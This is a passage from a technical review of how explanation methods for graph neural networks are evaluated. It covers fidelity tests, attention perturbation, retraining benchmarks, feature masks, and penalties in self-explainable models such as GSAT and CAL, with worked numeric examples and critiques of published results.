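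Distance's success is surprising because it ranks edges by how close they are to the target node, without using the model. It probably succeeds because of the size of the explanation. A node in Cora, one of the citation networks, has about four neighbours on average, so the ten nearest edges usually include all of the target's own. Removing them isolates the target, and a model that normally averages over neighbours may well change its prediction. A high Fidelity+ at ten edges is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model, unless the method clearly outperforms Distance.

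The rankings also depended on the data. On the synthetic graphs with houses, rings and grids, a variant of PageRank that measures closeness to the target did best, and Saliency was among the least accurate methods. On real graphs the order was reversed. In a case study of about 289,000 nodes from eBay's transaction records, GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected fraud, and its explanations were sufficient and necessary. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate masks for edges and node features, since edges and features both carry information about fraud.

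I would be cautious about averages over the ten public datasets, because some of the models had learned very little. The GCN classified 29% of test nodes correctly on a network of actors and 38% on one of the Wikipedia networks, with five classes in each. An explanation can still be faithful to a bad model, but its predictions may flip for almost any reason.

### Weakening one attention score at a time

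None of the twelve methods in GraphFramEx uses attention weights. Shin and colleagues ran the main perturbation test of attention. They had designed GAtt, the score that multiplies attention weights along the computation tree. They chose 100 target nodes in each of seven real datasets: four citation networks and three sets of university web pages. For each edge that could affect a target, they set only that edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They correlated these drops with the edge scores from GAtt and from averaged attention. They also computed an AUROC for how well each score identifies the edges that change the predicted class when perturbed.

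The table gives the range over all seven datasets, for models with two and three layers.

| Model and score | Correlation with loss of confidence | AUROC for a changed class |
|---|---|---|
| GAT, GAtt | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| GAT, averaged attention | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| GATv2, GAtt | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| GATv2, averaged attention | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.26 to 0.97 |

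Shin and colleagues conclude from these and other results that GNNs with attention are "highly explainable". The evidence for the ordinary GAT is good, with some qualifications. The correlations above are between the values themselves, so a few edges with large effects can dominate them. On Arxiv, the largest dataset, the correlation between ranks was only 0.26 with two layers and 0.18 with three, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the values. GAtt found the few edges that mattered a lot there but ranked the rest poorly. The main tests also used a single attention head. With eight heads, the correlations for three-layer GATs on the three smaller citation networks fell from 0.85–0.87 to 0.60–0.70.

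The claim fails for GATv2 on this measure. On Cora, the two-layer GATv2 had a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.85 for the GAT, which means that GAtt accounts for only about 1% of the variation in GATv2's lost confidence. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since GATv2 was slightly more accurate than the GAT (83% against 82%). SuperGAT, the third architecture, had correlations of 0.12 to 0.17 on the same dataset.

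Shin and colleagues reply that whether the prediction changes matters most in practice, and GAtt does much better on that measure. But those AUROCs seem to rest on very few cases. On Pubmed with a two-layer GATv2, random scores got an AUROC of 0.13. Random scores should get about 0.5 when there are many edges that change a prediction and many that don't, so probably only a handful changed one. The 0.997 that GAtt got on the same test may depend on the same handful.

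Shin and colleagues suggest that attention is so much less faithful in GATv2 than in GAT because GAT's static attention, a restriction that gives all nodes the same ranking of senders, makes the weights more predictive. The test itself may also work badly for GATv2.

Zeroing a score strengthens an edge whose score was negative, as noted earlier, and this can decide the result. Suppose the four neighbours have equal attention scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.25, and the messages are again 8, 2, 0 and −4. The common score could be 2, 0 or −2 without making any difference to the model. But it makes a large difference to the test:

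| Score of every neighbour | A's weight after its score is set to 0 | Total | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| −2 | 0.71 | 5.5 | 1.00 |

Adding the same constant to all of a node's attention scores leaves the softmax output unchanged but changes the result of this test. The same edge in the same working model can therefore look crucial, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the constant.

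The problem should be worse in GATv2. In an ordinary GAT, LeakyReLU shrinks a raw value of −2 to −0.4, and raising that to zero multiplies the edge's share before normalisation by only 1.5. In GATv2 the final score can stay at −2, and raising that to zero multiplies the share by 7.4. This might account for part of the gap between the models. Checking this would require counting the negative scores or repeating the test by subtracting a fixed amount from each tested edge's score. Subtraction always weakens the edge, and its effect stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores.

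Methods that change one edge at a time, including Occlusion, can also miss the combined effect of several edges. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group, whose bonds may contribute far more together than the sum of their separate effects. Its method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups of nodes around those with the most neighbours, then removes whole groups and measures the effect.

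SeeExplainer keeps a group of edges if removing it has a larger effect than removing an average single edge. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the group's edges work together, but five edges that each have exactly the average effect and don't interact would also pass easily, because their effects add up. A fair test of joint effects would compare the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each edge alone.

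### When a cut graph is unlike the training data

All these tests assume that a changed prediction shows how the removed edges contributed to the original prediction. But a model's prediction can also change because the cut graph is unlike anything in its training data, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. If a GNN was trained only on whole molecules, its prediction for a fragment may have little to do with how it classified the whole molecule.

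Amara and colleagues gave a trained GNN only the fragments that an explainer had selected from harmful molecules in the MUTAG dataset. The GNN's internal vectors for these fragments lay closer to those of harmless molecules, and it classified the fragments as harmless. Fidelity− would give the explainer a worse score for this, even if a fragment had led the model to classify the whole molecule as harmful.

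They also deleted edges from graphs that contain a planted motif, either a house or a grid, in three orders: motif first, motif last, and at random. Accuracy fell in all three cases. If accuracy depended only on losing useful edges, deleting the motif last should do no harm until the deletions reach it, so part of the damage came from cutting up the graph.

As a result, ordinary fidelity scores were hard to interpret. On BA-2motifs, random edge scores had the best sufficiency of all the methods. On a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the best scores came from reversing the planted explanation, so that every unimportant edge counted as important. The planted explanations scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on most datasets. This could mean that the models didn't use the planted motifs, as with the "lazy" GNNs that treat one class as a default, or that the isolated motifs were too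 unfamiliar to the models, and fidelity alone can't show which.

The results also depend on how edges are removed. A tester can delete an edge, along with any nodes left without edges, or keep the edge and set its weight to zero. The three best methods differed between the two procedures on five of the six datasets.

### Removing less, or retraining the model

One remedy is to remove less of the graph at a time, so that the model is tested on nearly whole graphs. A measure called robust fidelity removes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it, repeats this many times and averages the results. Its version of Fidelity− keeps the explanation and removes only a random part of the rest of the graph.

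But removing only a few edges at a time can miss redundant ones. In the earlier model with two redundant neighbours, the score falls from 2 to 0 only if both messages are missing. Removing both lowers the probability of the class from 0.88 to 0.50, so ordinary Fidelity+ is 0.38. If the tester removes each edge independently with a probability of 10%, both disappear in only 1% of the samples, and the average drop is 0.004. The explanation is correct and complete, but it looks almost worthless by this measure. Removing a larger share of the edges would reveal the redundancy, but the model would again be tested on unfamiliar graphs.

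The other remedy is to train the model further on cut graphs. In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues use one explainer to rank the edges in every training and test graph, delete the top 10% from each, continue training the model on the cut training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted edges carried information that the remaining ones couldn't replace.

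On the graphs with houses and grids, this fixed the problem. Accuracy dropped sharply after the first 10% of deletions when the planted motif was deleted first, and did not fall when the motif was deleted last. With random deletion, accuracy began to fall after 20%.

The explainers Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Occlusion and PGExplainer did no better than random edge scores. GNNExplainer was among the better methods, and beat the gradient-based ones on every dataset except Benzene, another set of molecules. Without retraining, the same study mostly ranked these methods in the opposite order. GraphFramEx also ranked a gradient method first, although it tested different tasks and models.

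GNNExplainer's good result is only weak evidence for its explanations, however. It did about as well as the planted explanations, but so did random scores, because on every dataset but Benzene, deleting random edges hurt the model about as much as deleting the planted motif. Amara and colleagues suggest that random choices include a few important edges by luck, and that losing a few is enough to hurt the model when the edges work together. When random and planted edges score the same, the test can detect very bad explanations but can't distinguish good ones from arbitrary ones.

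*On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024), which also retrains models, found that GNNExplainer's scores were close to arbitrary. This result is compatible with GInX-Eval's, though GInX-Eval describes its own more favourably.

Retraining also has a basic problem because it leaves the tester with a different model. In the chemist's data, harmful molecules are also bigger. Suppose the original GNN uses only the nitro groups, and an explainer correctly marks them. If the tester deletes the nitro groups and retrains, the new model learns to use size instead and stays accurate. The nitro groups then look unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. GInX-Eval measures whether the data contains a substitute for the deleted edges, which is useful to know, but faithfulness depends on what the original model did.

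MUTAG seems to have many such substitutes. After Amara and colleagues deleted half of its edges at random and retrained the model, it still classified 85% of the molecules correctly.

Retraining can also leak the class label through the pattern of removed edges. If an explainer deletes a house from every graph of one class and a grid from every graph of the other, a new model might learn to recognise the gaps. Accuracy would then stay high because the deletions were consistent within each class. F-Fidelity, a later measure, avoids this by fine-tuning the model on randomly cut graphs and then testing it with random partial removal. The same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer. It still differs from the original model, but the explainer being tested doesn't affect how.

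Setting edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges causes a similar leak. In GInX-Eval, accuracy fell only about a tenth as much with zero weights as with deletion. Amara and colleagues think the retrained model could still learn from the zero-weighted edges.

### Bounds on unfaithfulness, and random edges

Instead of cutting one graph, a tester can ask whether an explanation holds up across many similar graphs. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, make small random changes to a node's features and rewire a few of its edges, which gives a set $K$ of variants of the node, including the original. They then apply the same explanation to every variant and average the difference between the model's class probabilities with and without the mask:

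$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u'\in K}\big\|f(G_{u'})-f(t(E_u,G_{u'}))\big\|_2$$

Here $t(E_u,G_{u'})$ is the variant's graph after removing everything outside the explanation $E_u$. The result measures unfaithfulness, so lower is better. It is similar to Fidelity−, but it accounts for all classes, and an explanation that works for one graph by coincidence gets a worse score.

They prove that this quantity can't exceed

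$$\gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the node's vector when the model loses everything outside the explanation. The factor $\gamma$ comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each step of the network can magnify a difference. In the four-neighbour example, keeping only A changes the score by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. The sigmoid function never changes faster than a quarter of its input, so the probability can't move by more than 0.125. It actually moves by 0.06.

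So the bound guarantees that an explanation is close to faithful if the rest of the graph barely affects the node's vector, or if the network has small weights. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the measured unfaithfulness of each of nine explainers stayed within its bound, and ranking the explainers by bound or by measured unfaithfulness gave similar orders (rank correlation 0.72). But calculating the bound requires running the masked model to find $\Delta$, and the same run can be used to measure the change in the prediction directly. The bound is mainly useful for explaining why the same mask can be more faithful for one network than for another.

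The comparison with random edges was more revealing. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges from each method and found that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of their nine datasets. Two of the datasets show how the mask methods did:

| Edges chosen by | Unfaithfulness, credit defaults | Unfaithfulness, Arxiv | Instability, credit defaults | Instability, Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
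| Random choice | 0.020 | 0.431 | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.381 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.586 | 0.036 | 0.125 |

GNNExplainer is indistinguishable from random choice on both datasets. The credit data may not be a fair test, because all four rows are close to zero, while keeping random node features gave 0.098. The credit model probably relies mostly on a person's own features, so the choice of edges hardly matters. Arxiv is a better test because the choice of edges clearly matters there, and PGExplainer does beat random choice. GraphMask is the best of the four on one dataset and the worst on the other.

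Wang and colleagues also test small changes, but with a different measure. They call a subgraph faithful if a small change affects the model's output on the subgraph in the same way as its output on the full graph. This standard is hard to meet, because changing an edge that the subgraph leaves out can't affect the output on the subgraph. By this measure, their method, KEC, was up to a thousand times more faithful than earlier ones, but the comparison favours KEC because they designed it to optimise this measure.

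### How small changes to a graph alter a mask

The two instability columns in the table show how much an explanation changes when the node changes slightly, measured as the average difference between the mask for the original node and the mask for a variant. GNNExplainer's instability was 0.375 on the credit data and 0.376 on Arxiv.

If two selections each contain 25% of the edges, chosen independently at random, the share of edges that appear in only one of them is on average 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. GNNExplainer's explanations of a node and of its near-copy therefore overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

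Part of this could be due to GNNExplainer's random starting values rather than the changes to the graph. Running GNNExplainer twice on the same unchanged graph would separate the two causes. The problem for users is much the same either way, because repeating the analysis may give a different explanation.

GraphMask was far more stable, perhaps because a single network produces all its masks. But PGExplainer also uses a single network and was about as unstable as random choice, so a single network is not enough to make a method stable. Stability also doesn't imply faithfulness, since GraphMask was both the most stable and the least faithful of the four methods on Arxiv.

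Adversarial changes to a graph can disrupt an explanation much more than random ones. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) searched for the edges whose addition or deletion would change an explanation most. The attack had to keep the original explanatory edges in the graph and nearly preserve the distribution of connections per node, and the GNN still had to predict the correct class. The attacker knew the explainer's loss function and original output, but not its internal parameters.

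Changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. The attacks also worked on another type of explainer, which fits a simpler model to the GNN. Changing two edges replaced half of its explanation. Li and colleagues describe a possible attack on a social network. A GNN flags a malicious user because of links to other malicious accounts. The attacker adds links from that user to a few ordinary people. The GNN still flags the user, but the explainer now points to the ordinary people, who may come under suspicion.

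These are worst cases that an attacker searched for, so they don't show how often explanations change by accident. A changed explanation can also be correct. The added edges carry messages, so the GNN may reach the same class for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should then change. To show that the explainer is wrong, a tester would have to remove the old and the new explanatory edges separately from the altered graph and check which removal affects the prediction more.

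## What feature masks reveal about node features

Like an attention weight, an edge mask applies to a whole message, so it can show that neighbour A mattered but not whether A's age or income mattered. GNNExplainer therefore learns a second mask, over features. This mask is harder to define than the edge mask, because a GNN can run without an edge but needs a value for every input feature, including the masked ones.

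### The mask and the substitution

GNNExplainer applies the same feature mask $F$ to every node in the explanation. It learns this mask together with the edge mask and penalizes the size and entropy of both. Ying and colleagues also cap the number of features in an explanation at $K_F$, which they set to 5 for all datasets.

The simplest way to apply the mask is to multiply each feature by its mask value, so that a masked feature becomes 0. Ying and colleagues point out that this can miss important features whose values are already close to zero. They use a substitution instead:

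$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j F_j \le K_F$$

Here $X_S$ contains the real features of the nodes in the explanation, $Z$ contains random values drawn from the data, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask value is 1, $Z$ cancels out and the model receives the real feature. Where it is 0, the model receives the random value. Mask values between 0 and 1 give a blend of the two.

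### When zero is a meaningful value

Suppose a GNN predicts whether a bank customer will repay a loan, and its score is 2 minus the number of payments they have missed. A customer who has missed none gets a score of 2, which corresponds to a 0.88 probability of repayment. The model uses no other feature, so the number of missed payments should get a mask value of 1.

If masking means multiplying a feature by its mask value, a feature whose value is 0 stays at 0 whatever the mask value is. Changing the mask value therefore doesn't affect the prediction, so the size penalty pushes the mask value to 0, and the feature looks irrelevant even if it is the only one that matters.

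Suppose half of all customers have missed no payments and the other half have missed four. With sampled replacement and a mask value of 0, the model gives a probability of 0.88 half the time and 0.12 the other half, for an average of 0.50. With a mask value of 1, the probability is always 0.88. GNNExplainer's average loss falls from 1.13 to 0.13 as the mask value rises, which easily outweighs a small size penalty.

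Setting a masked feature to zero can also exaggerate its importance. If a customer has missed four payments, replacing the 4 with 0 gives them a perfect record instead of an unknown one. The predicted probability of repayment rises from 0.12 to 0.88, whereas replacing the 4 with a random value would give 0.50 on average.

Sampling helps only if there are enough draws. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, object that GNNExplainer draws $Z$ only once, before it optimises the mask. In the loan example, a single draw of 4 would make the feature look decisive, and a single draw of 0 would make it look irrelevant. Their alternative replaces one feature at a time, averages the model's probability over many draws and reports the drop, which is 0.38 in the loan example. It sets negative drops to 0, so it discards evidence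 against the prediction.

Li and Saúde compared the two methods on a 60-node graph where only the second of two features depended on the label. Both methods picked the right feature in all ten runs. The error in the optimised mask's scores varied more between runs (standard deviation 0.03) than the error from repeated sampling (0.0004). But choosing between two features is an easy test, and a mask over hundreds of features could be much less stable.

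Random replacement can also create impossible inputs. If a method draws each feature separately, it may produce a 19-year-old customer with 30 years of employment, and the model's response to that input may reveal little about real customers. For yes-or-no features, a mask value of 0.5 can produce a feature value of 0.5, which no real node has.

### What a shared mask hides

GNNExplainer uses one feature mask for all nodes, so it can't show that a feature matters at one node and not at another. Suppose a fraud detector adds 2 to an account's score if the account is new, and 2 more if its neighbour has made a large transfer. The account and its neighbour are both new, and both have made large transfers. Only two of these four facts affect the score, but the mask has just one entry for "new" and one for "large transfer". Both entries get high values, so the explanation marks all four facts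 as important.

Adding an edge mask doesn't solve this, because it scales everything in the neighbour's message equally.

A shared mask can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model compares an account's activity $x_v$ with its neighbour's activity $x_u$ and computes a score of $1 + 3x_v - 3x_u$. If both values are 1, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Multiplying both values by the same mask value leaves the score at 1, so the size penalty removes the feature. But setting only the account's activity to 0 would lower the probability to 0.12, and setting only the neighbour's to 0 would raise it to 0.98. Replacing the two nodes' values with independent random ones would reveal that the feature matters, but a single mask value couldn't show that it has opposite effects at the two nodes.

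### Two features with the same information

The size penalty causes a further problem when features are correlated. Suppose a lender records income twice, from a tax return and from a pay slip, and both features equal 1 for one customer. The model multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1.9, then adds the results, so it relies on the two almost equally.

With zero replacement and no entropy penalty, a size weight of 0.1 gives mask values of 1 and 0.47, while a size weight of 0.23 gives 1 and 0. The L1 penalty increases by the same amount for every unit of mask value, so the explainer uses the slightly more effective feature first. The model is then already confident, and the second feature adds too little to offset its penalty. If the two features had exactly equal weights, which one the mask favored would depend on the starting values, as it does for redundant edges.

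A mask value of 0 can mean that the model ignores a feature, or that another feature made it unnecessary. One way to distinguish the two is to exclude the other feature and run the explainer again.

### The 2019 examples and Zorro

There is much less evidence about feature masks than about edge masks. Ying and colleagues showed two examples and gave no score for either. For one molecule from MUTAG, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, while a gradient method also gave high scores to irrelevant features. But those four elements are among the most common in organic molecules, so a method that only counted atoms might highlight them too.

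In the second example, a node in BA-Community, GNNExplainer picked out a feature that Ying and colleagues describe as important for the node's structural role. The features in this dataset differ between the two communities, so they can help a model identify a node's community but not its position in a house.

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, replaced the soft masks with a step-by-step search. Their method, Zorro, starts with nothing selected and adds one node or one feature at a time, choosing from up to ten candidates of each kind. It measures each candidate set $S$ by what they call RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how much a message can be compressed without losing too much:

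$$\mathcal F(S)=P_Z\big[\Phi(Y_S)=\Phi(X)\big], \qquad Y_S = X\odot M + Z\odot(1-M)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the model's predicted class, and $M$ is 1 for every selected feature of every selected node and 0 elsewhere. RDT-Fidelity is the share of random replacements that leave the predicted class unchanged. Funke and colleagues estimate it from 100 draws and stop the search when it reaches 0.85 or 0.98.

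Zorro still can't select one feature at one node and a different feature at another, because $M$ includes every combination of the selected nodes and features.

Funke and colleagues used four GNN architectures to compare explainers on 300 nodes from each of three citation networks, whose node features record which words occur in each paper. They also measured the entropy of each feature mask after rescaling its values to sum to 1. Lower entropy means that the mask concentrates on fewer features.

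| Method | Feature-mask entropy, GCN on Cora | RDT-Fidelity, GCN on Cora | RDT-Fidelity, all 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 2.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 7.27 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 4.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Nothing selected | – | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.42 |

Zorro keeps searching until it reaches a fidelity threshold, so its high fidelity is expected. The small size of its feature masks is more informative. Their entropy of 2.69 corresponds to about 15 equally weighted words out of Cora's 1,433.

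The entropy of GNNExplainer's mask was 7.27, which is the maximum for 1,433 word features to two decimal places, so the mask was nearly uniform. A few words could still have stood out, because the entropy would also round to 7.27 if five words had a mask value of 1 and all the others had 0.5.

A retraining test gives better evidence about the ranking. Funke and colleagues added up each method's feature masks over Cora's training nodes, kept only the top-ranked words and trained a new GCN on them. Accuracy was 0.72 with Zorro's top ten words, compared with 0.79 with all 1,433 words. Models trained on GNNExplainer's top words did poorly, and those trained on the gradient methods' top words did better. Like other retraining tests, this one mainly shows which words are useful for the task. Even so, it gives no sign that GNNExplainer's nearly uniform masks ranked the words well.

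The low RDT-Fidelity of the gradient method turned out to depend on how the test used its mask. A soft mask with low values replaces most of every feature with noise, even if it ranks the features well. When Funke and colleagues kept the top half of each mask in full and replaced the rest, the gradient method rose from 0.15 to 0.89 on Cora with a GCN, while GNNExplainer rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The order of the two methods reversed. (Half of Cora's features is still more than 700 words, far too many for a readable explanation.)

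Funke and colleagues also ran a version of Zorro that excludes the nodes or features already selected and then looks for further explanations. About half of the 300 nodes had between 2 and 10 separate explanations that reached the 0.85 threshold. This suggests that a single small explanation often leaves out other evidence that would have been enough, though it doesn't test the L1 penalty directly.

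The *BAGEL* benchmark (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) also uses RDT-Fidelity. Its results for GNNExplainer and Zorro on the citation networks are the same numbers, from largely the same researchers, so they aren't an independent replication. BAGEL also tests two more gradient methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which scored 0.44 and 0.45 on Cora with a GCN.

### Planted features that the model may not use

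Agarwal and colleagues scored feature masks against a correct answer built into the data. In their standard ShapeGGen graph, 4 of the 11 features depend on the label.

| Method | Agreement with planted features (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.281 | 0.016 | 0.997 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.281 | 0.017 | 0.999 |
| Plain gradient | 0.306 | 0.015 | 0.925 |
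| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.917 |

GNNExplainer did no better than random on any of the three measures. Agarwal and colleagues call all the explanations "highly faithful" in one place, but elsewhere they call the best faithfulness result relatively weak because it beats random choice by only 0.001. The second reading is more useful, because the test can't show that an explainer works if random features score almost as well.

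The low unfaithfulness of random features also suggests that the GNN hardly used node features. When Agarwal and colleagues masked nodes instead, random masks had an unfaithfulness of 0.579. ShapeGGen creates the informative features from the labels, which are based on motif counts, so a GNN can learn the task from the structure, the features or both. If this GNN mostly counted motifs, the informative features were the wrong explanation of its predictions, and GNNExplainer's low agreement with them is weak evidence against GNNExplainer.

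Unfaithfulness tended to be lower when 8 of 11 features were informative than when 4 of 21 were, but the differences were minimal.

### Can edge and feature masks be told apart?

Removing an edge also removes the features it carries. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each with a single feature equal to 1. One model counts the neighbours and another adds up their features, and both then subtract 1.5.

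| Change | Score when the model counts neighbours | Score when the model adds up features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Delete one edge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the edge but set that neighbour's feature to 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An edge mask gives the same result for both models, although only one uses the node features. A feature mask reveals the difference here because it doesn't affect the other model, which only counts.

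With the model that adds up features, however, a joint mask is ambiguous. Edge-mask values of 0.5 with a feature-mask value of 1 give the same score as edge-mask values of 1 with a feature-mask value of 0.5. If both masks have the same size weight, the penalty is lower for the first option, because its mask values add up to 2.5 instead of 3.5. The first total is smaller only because there are three edges and one feature.

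Rathee and colleagues found signs of this problem in practice. They turned film reviews into graphs of words, where each node's features are a word vector that people can't interpret. They therefore tested GNNExplainer's node scores alone, with all features left intact. With a GCN, keeping only the top-ranked nodes lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.56, and removing them raised it by 0.01. When a plain gradient ranked the nodes, keeping only the top ones lowered the probability by 0.02 and removing them lowered it by 0.39, which is far better on both measures. They suggest that it may be wrong to use one half of a jointly learned explanation without the other.

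That can't be the full explanation, because with a GIN, GNNExplainer did about as well as the gradient (0.24 and 0.32, against 0.25 and 0.31). Relearning the node scores with the feature mask fixed at 1 would show how much of the GCN result comes from learning the two together.

RDT-Fidelity avoids part of the confusion by changing only features and leaving every edge in place, but this means it doesn't test structure. If every node had the same feature, random replacements would change nothing, and an empty explanation would score 1 even for a GNN that relied entirely on the shape of the graph.

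Adding edges doesn't separate the influence of links from that of words either. In another BAGEL test on Cora, Rathee and colleagues linked each misclassified paper to ten training papers of its correct class and retrained the GNN. For the papers that a GCN now classified correctly, GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the added neighbours, more than any other method found. This is good evidence that GNNExplainer can find influential neighbours. But each new edge also brought in another paper's words, so we can't tell whether the model used the link or the words.

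Li and Saúde tried to determine whether structure or features were the key factor by comparing explanations within and between classes. They chose structure if nodes of the same class had similar explanatory subgraphs, and features if such nodes had similar feature scores. This method gave the expected answer on a graph where all features were constant and on one where only features determined the labels. On PubMed, a citation network of diabetes papers, it identified features as the key factor. However, Li and Saúde had set the weight of each PubMed edge from the correlation between the word features of the papers it linked, so the structure already contained feature information. Similar explanations within a class also don't prove that the model relied on the structure or features they highlight.

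More recent methods treat structure and features together. *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) looks for the smallest combined change to edges and features that flips a prediction. Its loss multiplies the penalty for edge changes by $1-\alpha$ and the penalty for feature changes by $\alpha$. Suppose that deleting one edge, with a penalty of 1, would flip the prediction, and so would changing one feature, with a penalty of 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edge has the lower weighted penalty (0.5 against 0.75), but with $\alpha = 0.3$, the feature does (0.45 against 0.7). Either change flips the prediction, but which one appears in the explanation depends on $\alpha$, not on how much the model relied on each.

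*TACENR* (2026) explains a node's position in a model's representation space by learning a function that predicts which nodes the model represents similarly. It distinguishes the node's own attributes from its proximity to other nodes and from structural features. Proximity and structural features played a significant role in its experiments. But linked nodes often have similar attributes, so the learned function might assign to proximity some importance that belongs to the attributes, much as an L1 penalty can keep one of two features that record income and drop the other. A direct check would change the attributes in the original model's input while keeping the links fixed, and then change the links while keeping the attributes fixed.

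## Models trained with built-in masks or penalised attention

A post-hoc explainer runs a frozen model on cut-down graphs that may look nothing like its training data. A self-explainable GNN avoids this problem by training an extractor, which sets the mask, together with a classifier, which predicts from the masked graph, from the start. The drawback is that any penalty on the mask changes the model as well as the explanation.

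### Training the mask and the model together

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models with built-in masks usually work. A GNN processes the whole graph, and a small network like PGExplainer's turns the resulting node vectors into a mask value for each edge. The GNN then runs again on the masked graph to predict the label. During training, the model uses random noise to sample a subgraph from the mask values. At test time, it uses the soft values directly.

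Gradient descent adjusts the extractor and the classifier together to reduce

$$-\log P(y \mid G\odot M)+\beta\,R(M)$$

where $y$ is the true label, $M$ is the mask and $R$ is a penalty with weight $\beta$. GNNExplainer's loss has the same form, but there only the mask can change.

Suppose every molecule in the chemist's data has 30 bonds and contains two clues. A model can reach a prediction loss of 0.20 using the nitro group, which covers 3 bonds, or 0.12 using a second pattern that covers all 30. If $R$ is the average mask value, the totals are $0.20+0.1\beta$ for the nitro group and $0.12+\beta$ for the larger pattern. The larger pattern has the lower total when $\beta$ is below about 0.09, and the nitro group does when $\beta$ is above it. A heavy built-in penalty can therefore produce a model that uses only 3 bonds, whereas a heavy post-hoc penalty could produce an explanation that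 shows 3 bonds for a model that uses all 30.

### The losses of SMGNN, GSAT, CAL and DIR

SMGNN, which Azzolin and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, has the simplest penalty, the average mask value:

$$-\log P(y \mid G\odot M)+\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e m_e$$

This is the size penalty divided by the number of edges $|E|$, so it pushes the mask value $m_e$ of an unimportant edge towards 0.

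GSAT works differently. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, object that a size limit makes little sense when explanations vary in size. Some chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble consist of a single chlorine atom, while others have ten carbon atoms. GSAT therefore limits how much information the mask lets through. It keeps each edge with probability $p_e$ and penalises the divergence of $p_e$ from a fixed rate $r$:

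$$\beta\sum_e\Big[p_e\log\frac{p_e}{r}+(1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\Big]$$

The penalty is zero when $p_e = r$, so an unimportant edge gets a score of $r$ rather than 0. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept and 1.20 for one that is certain to be deleted. Thresholding such a mask at 0.5 would highlight every unimportant edge.

The neighbours A, B, C and D, with contributions of +2, +0.5, 0 and −1, show the difference. To isolate the penalties, the classifier stays fixed here:

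| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, β = 0.2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| GSAT, β = 0.1, r = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

SMGNN's penalty gives C and D the same score, as GNNExplainer's did. GSAT's penalty gives C a score of exactly $r$, gives supporting edges higher scores, and gives D a lower one. In this example, a reader who knows $r$ can therefore use GSAT's scores to identify the negative evidence that a size penalty hides.

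CAL, from Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, has no size penalty at all. It splits each graph into a "causal" part and a "trivial" part, and an edge's two mask values add up to 1. Its loss has three terms:

- The causal part should predict the label.
- The trivial part should give every class the same probability.
- The causal part should still predict the label after the model combines its vector with the vector of another graph's trivial part.

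The third term is meant to reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts. If most harmful molecules in the data contain carbon rings, pairing a nitro group with the remaining parts of many other molecules should make the model less likely to rely on rings.

However, a mask that keeps every edge can satisfy all three terms. The trivial part is then empty for every graph, so equal probabilities are easy to achieve, and adding an empty part from another graph changes nothing. Sui and colleagues argue that training won't produce this mask because the causal part has more mutual information with the label than the full graph does. That can't be literally true, because no subgraph computed from a graph can contain more information about the label than the graph itself, though a smaller input may still be easier to learn from.

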